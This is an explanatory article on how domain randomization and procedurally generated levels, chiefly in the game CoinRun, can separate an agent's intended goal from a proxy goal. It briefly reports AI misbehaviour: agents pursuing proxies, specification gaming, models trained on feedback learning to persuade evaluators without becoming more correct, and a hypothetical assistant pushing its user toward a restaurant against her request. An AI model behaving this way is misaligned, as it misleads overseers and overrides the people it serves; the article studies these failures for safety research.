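# Domain Randomization and Procedural Generation Against Proxy Goals

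## Goals, proxies and varied training environments

Domain randomization and procedural generation vary the environments in which an AI agent trains. In domain randomization, engineers randomize chosen features of a simulation, such as the lighting, the friction of a floor or the position of an object. In procedural generation, a program builds whole environments, so an agent can train in thousands of them instead of the few that could be designed by hand. Both techniques began as remedies for systems that performed badly outside their training environments. In the early 2020s, AI safety researchers started to test them against another problem, in which an agent stays skilful in a new situation but uses its skill for something its designers did not want.

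### Reinforcement learning and the game CoinRun

Most of this research uses reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. The agent, usually a neural network, receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and responds with an action, such as a jump. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a number called the reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one attempt at a level of a game, and the return is the total reward over the episode. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Over millions of steps, a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the policy earns a higher return on average. The reward affects the policy only through these adjustments. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the agent keeps following the policy it has learned whether or not it still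 receives a reward.

The standard example is CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level. A single coin lies at the far right, and between them are chasms and both fixed and moving obstacles. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The episode ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. In the version that safety researchers use, the coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns points. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel colour image centred on its character.

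The intended goal in CoinRun is to collect the coin, and the agent receives reward only for doing that. Reaching the right-hand end of the level is a proxy goal, or proxy for short. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines a proxy goal as a reward function that favours much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations, but radically different behaviour in some new ones. In an ordinary CoinRun level, an agent that heads for the end gets the coin when it arrives.

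An agent can do fairly well in CoinRun by moving right without seeing anything. The game later became part of Procgen, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). To find out what score was trivially achievable in each game, they trained an agent with its observations blanked out. In CoinRun it averaged about 5 points out of 10, so it reached the coin in roughly half of its episodes.

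In this literature, "goal" describes behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to performing some task well. Their definition does not require the system to have a desire or to represent the goal inside its network.

A level is one concrete instance of an environment, and a factor is any feature of the environment that the designer can hold fixed or vary: the position of the coin, the number of obstacles, the colour of the background. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort factors by what they change, which may be the starting layout, the dynamics (how actions alter the situation), the appearance, or the reward. Training draws its levels from some distribution, and the support of that distribution is the set of situations it can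 produce at all. Why the support matters is plain from what training tries to maximize. Write p(c) for the probability of drawing level c, and R(π, c) for the return that policy π can expect there. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return,

J(π) = Σ p(c) · R(π, c), summed over all levels c.

A level outside the support has p(c) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. Two policies that act the same on every level in the support therefore get the same score, even if they act differently elsewhere. Training for longer does not make their rewards differ. Which one training produces depends on the network, the training algorithm and chance.

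### Lost competence, misgeneralized goals and wrong rewards

An agent can leave the coin uncollected for different reasons, one of which is that it is bad at the level. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on only 100 CoinRun levels, the agents solved about 99 percent of those levels but only about 67 percent of new ones. The coin was at the right-hand end of the new levels too, so the agents that failed must have died or run out of time. They had overfitted, learning the particular levels rather than the game. Training on more levels reduced the overfitting. With an unlimited supply, the same network solved 90 percent of new levels, and a deeper network solved 98 percent.

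Goal misgeneralization is a different failure, in which an agent competently pursues a proxy in new situations even though its training reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives an early demonstration in CoinRun, where an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end of the level generally runs past a coin placed elsewhere.

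The score alone does not distinguish such an agent from an incompetent one, because CoinRun gives a reward of 0 both for missing the coin and for dying. Langosco and colleagues therefore define goal misgeneralization in terms of the agent's behaviour. They take the agent's trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in an episode, and compare how probable it is under two explanations. In the first, the agent is pursuing some goal, and the probability is averaged over the possible goals. In the second, the agent is a device that follows a rule without aiming at anything, and the probability is averaged over such rules. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if the reward is low and the trajectory is more probable under the first explanation.

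The researchers calculated the probability of goal-directedness in a small grid maze, treating every accessible square as a candidate goal. The probability was 0.9999 for a path that led to the goal's former location and about 0.07 for a policy that got stuck once its starting point had moved. They concede that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments, and for CoinRun they instead counted how often the agent reached the end of the level without the coin.

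Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would bring out the ability. On their account, an agent that can no longer reach the coin at all has a competence problem, whatever else it does.

The distinction matters for safety because incompetence causes accidents, while an agent that is good at pursuing the wrong goal can, as Langosco and colleagues point out, use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. The two problems also need different remedies. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), classes harms that come from missing ability or information as mistakes, and it addresses them largely by making AI systems more capable. Greater skill does not by itself correct a proxy goal, since a CoinRun agent that jumps better just gets past the coin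 more reliably.

When the reward itself is at fault, the result is usually called specification gaming. Suppose a designer of CoinRun, hoping to speed up learning, gave the agent a point for every stretch of ground it covered to the right. An agent that ran past coins would then be doing what it was rewarded for, though it might look exactly like an agent that had misgeneralized. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent that games its specification scores well on the reward function, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on the reward that trained it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the actual CoinRun reward as correctly specified, because the agent receives it if and only if it collects the coin.

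The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a real example of a faulty reward. In an experiment it cites, systems trained on human feedback became better at persuading evaluators that their answers were correct, although the answers were correct no more often than before. The report uses "proxy" for the imperfect goal that a developer or user gives the system, whereas in research on misgeneralization, a proxy is a goal that the agent picks up from a regularity in its training.

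Outside games, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from a wrong reward. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained so few harmful requests that "give an informative answer" earned as much reward as the intended goal, which would make this goal misgeneralization. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred the advice, in which case the reward was wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* observes that the two faults can also occur together.

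Varied training can correct a proxy goal only if the reward tracks the intended goal. Suppose an agent is meant to reach a coin but has learned to head for the right-hand end of the level. If the reward is for reaching the coin, moving the coin helps because the agent then gets no reward at that end. If the reward is for running right, the agent gets it wherever the coin is, so moving the coin doesn't help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that a reliable reward is available in exactly those levels where the goal and the proxy differ, and add that in practice rewards may be wrong in such corner cases.

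### Domain randomization and procedural generation

Domain randomization got its name in robotics. Training a robot in a simulator is cheap and safe, but simulators get friction, wear and the look of things slightly wrong, so a system that works in simulation often fails on the real machine. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) proposed varying the simulation so widely that the real world would look like one more variation, rather than trying to make the simulation more realistic. Other researchers had already randomized friction and delays, or trained a flying robot in simulated scenes with varied textures.

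Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects on a table. For each training image, they randomized the number and shape of distracting objects, the positions and textures of everything on the table, the lights, the camera's position and angle, and the image noise. The textures were deliberately unrealistic. After training, the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average.

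The designers set limits on even this generous randomization. The table's height never changed, and the camera stayed inside a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres around its usual place. The training distribution therefore excluded a taller table or a camera across the room.

Procedural generation comes from video games, and reinforcement learning researchers use it to address overfitting. A generator builds each level from a random seed, a number that determines every choice in the level's design, so a new seed gives a new level. CoinRun's generator accepts 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion. It varies the number of sections in a level, their length and height, the crates, the type and place of the obstacles, and the backgrounds, but not which end of the level the coin is at. Shah and colleagues drew on nearly 100 million generated levels when they repeated the CoinRun experiment, and in the game's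 default setting the coin is at the far right in every one.

A generator can therefore vary thousands of details and hold fixed the single factor that ties the proxy to the goal. A game could instead have one hand-drawn level, always with the same three obstacles, and move the coin in each episode. An agent trained on that game would probably die quickly in any other level, but running to the right-hand end would not have been enough during training. CoinRun's fixed coin was a design choice, and the same 2019 paper presents a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, that scatters several coins at random across the platforms.

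Domain randomization and procedural generation overlap in practice. The first term means that certain factors are set at random, and the second means that an algorithm builds the levels, so a single training run can involve both. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "domain randomization" for any training that draws from a fixed distribution of levels, including mazes built by a generator. Kirk and colleagues find it more useful to distinguish environments where the researcher can only choose a seed, which changes everything at once, from those where the researcher can set each factor separately. They argue that research needs the second kind of control, at least in combination with seeds. It is hard to study proxies without it, because an experimenter who wants to find out whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the right-hand end of the level has to be able to move the coin and leave everything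 else unchanged.

### From poor performance to wrong goals

Tobin and colleagues wanted accurate vision on a real table, and the makers of CoinRun wanted agents that could play levels they had not memorized. Neither group was concerned with what goals an agent pursues. Work on misgeneralization in 2022 connected these methods to goals. Shah and colleagues reason that a goal can misgeneralize when deployment includes a situation, absent from training, in which the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behavior. The natural response is to train on more situations, and they list domain randomization as one way to do so. Langosco and colleagues make the same proposal, but in their experiments the diversity from Procgen's generators was not enough, and the agents needed a different kind. The proposal is therefore to vary the factors that let a proxy earn reward, so that only pursuing the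 intended goal keeps earning it.

Using variation to prevent goal misgeneralization is awkward, because Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment among its preconditions. An agent trained on a handful of levels tends to memorize sequences of moves and fail on other levels. It needs varied training to develop skills robust enough to pursue a wrong goal in a new environment. Training on thousands of generated levels made CoinRun agents competent, but it also made them able to run past the coin. The proposed remedy is to add more variation by changing the coin's position, which the generator had kept at the end of every level.

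In CoinRun, it is easy to see that training needs to vary the coin's position. Shah and colleagues consider anticipating which kinds of diversity will matter a core difficulty, and they illustrate it with an imaginary assistant that arranged a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She usually met her friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" usually led to the same action. When the pandemic arrived and she asked for a video call, the assistant tried to persuade her to go out to dinner instead. Its training could have covered many friends, restaurants and evenings without including a pandemic, because nobody had thought to vary that.

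## How varying a feature separates a goal from its proxy

Varying a feature of the training environment corrects a proxy goal only if it changes which behaviour earns reward. In CoinRun, the agent receives the training reward R for taking the coin, while the proxy reward R′ would be given for reaching the right-hand end of the level. The agent never receives R′, which only describes what a misgeneralizing agent behaves as if it were maximizing.

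### Rewards that favour the same behaviour

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, describe goal misgeneralization in terms of these two rewards. Maximizing either one produces about the same behaviour on the training levels but different behaviour on the test levels, where the agent acts as if it were maximizing R′.

Both policies earn the same training score, so which one the agent learns depends partly on chance, such as the network's random starting weights, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to reach some solutions more readily than others that score equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal or would provide reward more often.

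Several proxies usually fit the same training. A CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level might be heading right or heading for the wall there. The training levels could not distinguish these possibilities, because the coin stood next to the wall and reaching the coin ended the episode. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by making the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

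The researchers compare this to a difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer a person's reward from their behaviour. If the behaviour is optimal under two different rewards, watching more of it does not help the observer tell which one the person is pursuing. The observer needs to see the person in a situation where the two rewards have different optimal actions.

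In training, a distinguishing level provides that situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define it in terms of optimal policies, which earn the highest possible return in the level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy well. It is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin. The definition is deliberately one-sided, since it depends on whether the level discourages the proxy and not on whether an agent pursuing the intended goal would score badly on the proxy reward, R′.

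### Randomizing a factor as an intervention

A designer can create distinguishing levels by placing the coin at random, independently of everything else in the level. In causal inference this is an intervention, setting a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Medical researchers do the same when they assign a drug at random. If patients chose their own treatment, their choice might depend on how sick they were, and random assignment removes that dependence.

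*Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) mentions a sound that accompanies the sunrise but does not cause it. Someone who made the sound at midnight would soon stop relying on it to predict sunrise. Randomizing the coin's position is the same kind of intervention, because the right-hand end of the level correlates with reward only when the generator puts the coin there. If the designer randomizes just a few levels, the correlation stays strong across training as a whole, but an agent that relies on it gets less reward in some of those levels.

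Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, use a theorem from causal inference to explain the success of domain randomization. They argue that if training includes an intervention on every variable that describes the environment, the data are enough to identify which variables directly cause the reward. The values don't have to be realistic. A table texture can be one that doesn't exist in the real world, as long as the texture varies during training, which is consistent with Tobin and colleagues' success with deliberately unrealistic textures.

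The theorem assumes a linear relationship with Gaussian noise, which hardly describes a game played from pixels. It also establishes only what can be learned from the data, and a network that already earns nearly full reward from a proxy may never learn it. Mozifian and colleagues themselves added a second training objective that pushes the network to ignore irrelevant variation, and found that robots generalized better with it than with randomization alone.

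A factor can vary during training and still be correlated with another. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that trains in heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic vary together because both follow a daily rhythm that the car does not observe. Training contains only two of the four combinations, and the car may fail when a special event fills the roads at night. Widening the range of brightness would not help, but drawing brightness and traffic independently would, because all four combinations would then occur.

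The same thing could happen in CoinRun. Suppose the generator placed coins all along the level but matched them to the scenery, putting them at the far end in forests and halfway along in deserts. The coin's position would cover its full range, but an agent could still find the coin by looking at the background.

Varying a feature independently also fails when the range is too narrow. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze, placing it at random within a region around the top right-hand corner and using a larger region for each successive agent. The agents used the corner as a proxy unless the region was quite large. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) similarly reports that, for robots that learn from demonstrations, domain randomization helped when the sampled settings overlapped enough with the test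 setting, and that randomizing irrelevant features could make performance worse.

### How much reward the proxy loses

Designers need not randomize every level. Let a be the randomized share, the fraction of training levels in which the coin's position is random. Let c now stand for the fraction of those randomized levels in which a coin-seeking policy gets the coin, and q for the fraction in which a policy that heads for the end picks it up by accident. In ordinary levels the two policies behave alike and earn the same. A coin is worth 10 points, so the proxy policy loses on average

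10 · a · (c − q) points per level.

Armstrong and colleagues provide a value for q. They trained an agent with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A crude policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.5 percent. The trained agent seems to have ignored coins in the middle of a level, whereas a policy that maximized R′ would dodge them, because taking a coin ends the episode before the agent can reach the end of the level.

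Suppose that a is 0.02, q is 0.59 and c is 0.95, a value chosen for illustration. The proxy policy then loses 10 × 0.02 × 0.36, or about 0.07 points per level. If both policies succeed in 95 percent of ordinary levels, the coin-seeking policy averages 9.50 points and the proxy policy 9.43. An engineer watching the scores would probably miss this difference. Each episode scores either 0 or 10, and at this success rate the random error in the average only shrinks to the size of the difference after roughly 900 episodes.

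The loss depends on c as much as on a. Armstrong and colleagues also used an estimate of the coin reward to briefly retrain an agent on levels with randomly placed coins. The agent then got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels. With that figure for c, the loss falls to about 0.025 points.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general result for returns scaled to between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss cannot exceed α, the share of distinguishing levels. If training can stop at any policy whose return is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, then training can stop at the proxy policy. In the CoinRun example, the proxy policy loses 0.0072 on this scale, so training to within 0.005 of the best return would rule it out, but training to within 0.01 would not.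 The theorem shows that misgeneralization is possible, but not how likely it is, because it leaves out inductive bias.

### Why so small a loss can steer training, and when it cannot

The 0.07-point difference is an average over many levels in which the two policies earn the same and a few randomized levels in which the proxy policy earns 3.6 points less. The training algorithm adjusts the weights after every batch of episodes, rather than comparing the average scores of two finished policies, so the randomized levels can affect the weights whenever they appear.

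Levels with a randomly placed coin come up often in training, even if they make up only 2 percent of the total. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents for 200 million steps. Since a CoinRun episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, that is at least 200,000 episodes, of which at least 4,000 would have a randomly placed coin. An agent that ran for the end and took the coin only by accident would miss it in about 1,600 of those 4,000. Going to the coin is also rewarded in the ordinary levels, so they do not cancel out the effect of these misses. In their experiment, randomizing 2 percent of levels was enough to greatly reduce misgeneralization.

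Ordinary levels may also lose influence as the agent improves. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and fitted a simple model of how the agents' preferences develop. Apart from a term that keeps behaviour somewhat random, the size of each update in the model is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent reaches its goal. This is about 0.24 when p is 0.59 and 0.05 when p is 0.95. If CoinRun worked the same way, a randomized level that the agent often failed would produce updates about five times as large as those from an ordinary level it had nearly mastered.

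The same effect can also work against the designer. Once an agent earns nearly full reward by running right, it learns little more about coins from ordinary levels and has to learn about them almost entirely from the randomized ones. Brown and Young saw something similar when they trained agents on one object and then on another that shared a feature with it. For example, if both objects were crosses but the colour changed, the agents came to value the new colour much less than they would have if the shape had also been new. The agents also kept their preferences from the first stage through the second.

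This suggests randomizing from the start instead of adding random coins once the agent is good at the game. But the order of training may not matter much. A version of Brown and Young's model that left out training order predicted the agents' preferences almost as well.

Even long training can fail when very few levels distinguish the goal from its proxy. In another maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues usually put the cheese on a dish, so heading for the dish was a proxy for reaching the cheese. When the cheese was off the dish in one training level in a thousand, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, they still misgeneralized after 1.5 billion steps.

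The number of different levels probably matters too. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, so 2 percent of them meant 2,000 levels with randomly placed coins. In a set of 100 levels, 2 percent would be only two, which an agent could memorize. If a is zero, or if c equals q, the proxy loses nothing and longer training makes no difference.

### Five premises, and how to break them in CoinRun

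The argument so far rests on five premises, and a small change to CoinRun is enough to break any one of them.

Training has to include distinguishing levels. If the designer puts the coin in random places but always seals it inside a wall, every policy earns zero reward, so the levels don't distinguish the goal from its proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a mild version of this problem, because walls cut off the cheese in about 7 percent of the mazes where they had placed it at random. Those mazes contributed nothing, which effectively made the share of distinguishing levels slightly smaller.

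Episode length can also affect whether a distinguishing situation occurs. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent earns reward for apples and loses it when monsters catch it. Shields protect the agent but earn nothing themselves. Monsters were almost always present in 25-step episodes, so an agent that always preferred shields did well. In longer episodes, that agent destroyed the monsters and kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and learned to switch to apples, without the researchers having to randomize anything new.

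The agent also has to be able to perceive the difference. If the coin were invisible, moving it would only make the agent search without seeing its target. The real coin is visible but small, and a trained agent may not detect it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that had trained with the coin at the end, and trained two helper policies to decide when that agent should ask an expert what to do.

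One helper received the game picture and asked for help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features and asked more often without the coin (13.4 percent) than with it (6.1 percent), apparently using ledges as its cue. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. A network might still learn to detect randomly placed coins if they appeared during training, since the picture contains the coin. But an agent that first encounters them late in training may have to learn to detect them first.

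A third premise is that the agent explores enough to find the reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the episodes it produces, so it learns nothing about routes it never tries. *Bad Habits* (2023) shows, in theory and in experiments, that following certain trajectories can lead agents to learn spurious correlations and form habits that fail when they leave those trajectories. *Breaking Habits* (2025) stresses that this can happen within a single environment, even if its rewards and dynamics don't change.

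The premise would fail in CoinRun if the agent started in the middle of the level and the random coins were far to the left, behind a long row of obstacles. An agent that always ran right would never reach a coin, so it would get no reward and no update would reinforce turning back. Langosco and colleagues gave their agents a small bonus for keeping their actions varied, which makes short detours more likely but would do little to get them through a long series of precise jumps. In the ordinary game the premise holds easily, because a randomly placed coin is often on or near the path to the end.

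Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a more extreme case when they tested methods that seek out the levels where an agent scores lowest. For most training distributions, about 80 percent of the cheese mazes these methods kept were unsolvable. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes, and the researchers suspect this was because the agents received reward too rarely to learn.

Even if an agent sees the coin and reaches it, its network must be able to learn the intended goal. For example, a CoinRun level could have two identical coins, only one of which gives a reward, and a sign at the start that shows which. Langosco and colleagues' agents saw one frame at a time and had no memory, so they would have to guess once the sign was out of view. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse the general case, in which levels look the same to the agent but require different behaviour. No single policy can be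 optimal in all of these levels, so some loss is unavoidable. In the formula, the best c that the network can achieve moves closer to q, and the incentive to give up the proxy shrinks.

Finally, the incentive has to outweigh the network's bias towards the proxy. This condition could fail if a designer shrank the coin to a single pixel, painted the end wall bright red and randomized only one level in ten thousand. Abdel Sadek and colleagues isolated the effect of bias in the maze with the dish. Their agents received each maze as a stack of grids, one of which marked the cheese, and the researchers varied how many marked the dish. When only one did, agents were fairly robust even if only a small share of levels were distinguishing levels. When more grids marked the dish, agents trained by domain randomization became much more likely to pursue it, although the levels and rewards had not changed.

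Such biases are hard to predict. Brown and Young found that an object's shape generally influenced their agents' later choices more than its colour, in line with earlier research on image-processing networks. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a maze where the agent had learned to seek a yellow line. Offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Both teams used similar networks and the same training algorithm. Among Brown and Young's features, the shape of a cross had the strongest influence and the colour black the weakest, so the bias may depend on the particular shapes and colours.

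## What procedurally generated games do and do not teach

The games used in these experiments came out of an effort to stop agents from memorizing. Until about 2018, researchers commonly trained and tested an agent on the same levels, especially in old Atari games, so a high score could mean that the agent had learned to play or only that it had learned one route. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) mentions a program called Brute, which searches for good sequences of button presses without ever looking at the screen. Brute had outscored the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 Atari games.

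### Seeds and memorized levels

Level generators such as CoinRun's make it harder for an agent to memorize levels. Each level starts from a number called a seed, which a formula turns into a long, random-looking sequence that the generator uses to make its choices. CoinRun's generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences several later choices. The same seed always gives the same level, so researchers can train an agent on one list of seeds and test it on others.

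Zhang and colleagues split their seeds this way in a grid maze, where an agent collects objects that give reward and avoids objects that reduce it. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes. The best agents reached the maximum training reward in every case, but those trained on only 10 mazes did badly in new ones.

The researchers then trained agents on mazes where nothing learned in one applied to the next, so an agent could score well only by memorizing. For each object in a maze, they flipped a coin to decide whether it would add or subtract reward, and they kept the result whenever that maze came up again. Agents trained on small sets of mazes still came close to the maximum score. Common safeguards, such as random starting positions, did not reliably prevent or reveal memorization.

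### How many levels close the gap

Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun to measure this effect. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply, always for 256 million steps, and repeated the experiment five times. The table gives the percentage of levels that agents solved with a small three-layer network and with a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
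|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 93 | 76 | 98 | 91 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

The number of levels an agent needs depends on its network and on the game. At 4,000 levels, the deeper network had nearly closed the gap between training and new levels, while the small one was still 12 points behind. In a maze game from the same study, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92 percent of those and 68 percent of new ones, and the gap did not fall to about one point until they had 64,000 mazes.

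The Procgen benchmark extended the comparison to 16 games in 2019. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap. Because such experiments take a lot of computation, they recommended a standard test in which an agent trains on 500 levels and then plays levels from the game's full distribution. They chose 500 because agents begin to generalize at about that number. A version that takes less computation uses 200 levels from an easier setting and 25 million steps.

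Another Procgen experiment imitated the old Atari practice of starting every episode on the same first level and advancing the agent through later levels in a fixed order as it completed them. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

More levels can also make the training levels easier to learn. In many Procgen games, once the training set was large enough, enlarging it further raised the training score. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which the easier levels teach skills that the harder ones require. They also picked one hard level from each of eight games, including CoinRun, and agents trained only on that level never earned any reward.

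An agent can also overfit to the generator. For *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) wrote generators for four arcade games and gave the agent a new level in every episode. In one game, Frogs, a frog crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal. The generator put the frog in the bottom row and the goal in the top row, then filled the rows between with road, water or forest. At the highest difficulty, a generator of this kind could produce about 10²⁴ different levels.

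The best Frogs agents won 57 percent of hard generated levels and none of the five human-designed levels. One of those five has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces, but the researchers could not fully explain the other failures. They noticed that the agent always moved towards the goal, and suspected that Frogs was easy to navigate because the goal was always at the top of the screen. Because of that placement, nobody could tell from any of the 10²⁴ levels whether the agent was heading for the goal or just going up.

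In Solarfox, where the player collects diamonds, the researchers raised the difficulty only when the agent won. The agent never reached the hard levels and spent much of its time hovering near its starting point, probably because the easy levels had diamonds there.

### When the best training policy is the wrong one

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that poor generalization comes from the training objective as well as from too few training levels. The policy that scores best on a limited set of levels may not be the best one for new levels, even when both sets come from the same distribution.

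In one thought experiment, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. With enough practice it can read the maps of all its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it could read only 80 percent of the maps in new zoos, it would do better there by looking through the windows, although that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

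The map contains everything the robot needs, but the robot has not seen enough maps to know how to read a new one. Ghosh and colleagues treat this ignorance as if part of the environment were hidden. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical description of an environment whose current state the agent can see. In a partially observable one, a POMDP, some of the state is hidden. After training on a set of levels D, many different MDPs are still consistent with what the agent has experienced, and each has some probability P(M | D). In what the researchers call the epistemic POMDP, every episode begins by drawing one of these MDPs at random without telling the agent which. A policy's return there is

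J(π) = Σ P(M | D) · J_M(π), summed over the possible MDPs M,

where J_M(π) is the return the policy would earn if M were the real environment. The researchers prove that this equals the policy's expected return at test time, provided that the real environment comes from the prior distribution used to calculate the probabilities.

The best policy for such a problem generally needs memory, since what happens in an episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in. Ghosh and colleagues showed this with a game in which an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its type until the guess is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm produced an agent that kept repeating the same guess.

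Suppose that, given the agent's training, a new picture has an 80 percent chance of being a shirt and a 20 percent chance of being a coat. In an episode of 20 guesses, an agent that always answers "shirt" loses 4 points on average, while one that tries "shirt" and then "coat" loses 0.2. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. It answers "shirt" two times in three and loses about 0.8 points on average.

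The researchers turned the idea into a training method called LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalizes each for departing from a combined policy. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat standard training on new levels in three of the four Procgen games they tried and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 mazes, standard training left the agent worse at new mazes than before training, but LEEP avoided this.

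The method would probably do little about a proxy goal in CoinRun. Every random sample of ordinary levels has the coin at the right-hand end, so the reward would not lead the four policies to pursue different goals. The theory could represent uncertainty about the goal if the prior included environments with the coin elsewhere, but a designer would first have to think of them.

### The diversity hypothesis

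Varied levels may also make a network easier to understand. In 2020, researchers trained a CoinRun agent for about 2 billion steps, then searched its network for features, meaning patterns of activity that respond to particular things on the screen. They found features for coins, saws and enemies in the third of the network's five image-processing layers. To check the saw feature, they edited the network to ignore it. The share of levels in which a saw killed the agent rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while deaths from other causes barely changed.

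The researchers then proposed the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level. CoinRun's generator rearranges objects, and they found interpretable features for objects. But the game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the features in the network's earliest layers seemed to be mostly memorized combinations of colours.

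As a test, they trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels, and two researchers separately judged how often eight features in each network made sense. On average, the researchers rated about 20 percent of the features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, 68 percent with 10,000 levels and 84 percent with 100,000. Over the same range, success on new levels rose from about 63 to 99 percent. A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how long each level lasted, using irrelevant background objects.

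The evidence is weak because the judgements were subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 percent. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The researchers called their hypothesis highly unproven.

Finding a readable coin feature in a network is not enough to determine the agent's goal. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. The researchers imagined two networks whose estimated chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. One adds 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, while the other adds 3 for the coin and subtracts 1 for the wall. Their estimates would match in every level the generator can produce, but would differ for a coin with no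 wall beside it.

### What stays constant in training and testing

CoinRun and Procgen draw their training and test levels from the same generator. If a feature is the same in every level, the test cannot show whether the agent depends on it. The deeper network's 98 percent on new CoinRun levels shows that it could handle unfamiliar obstacles. But an agent that had learned only to reach the right-hand end could have earned the same score, because the coin is always there. Testing on a million more levels would not have distinguished it from an agent that had learned to get the coin. Similarly, in the Procgen games Ninja and Climber, the rewarded mushroom is always at the end of the level and the last platform always holds a star, respectively.

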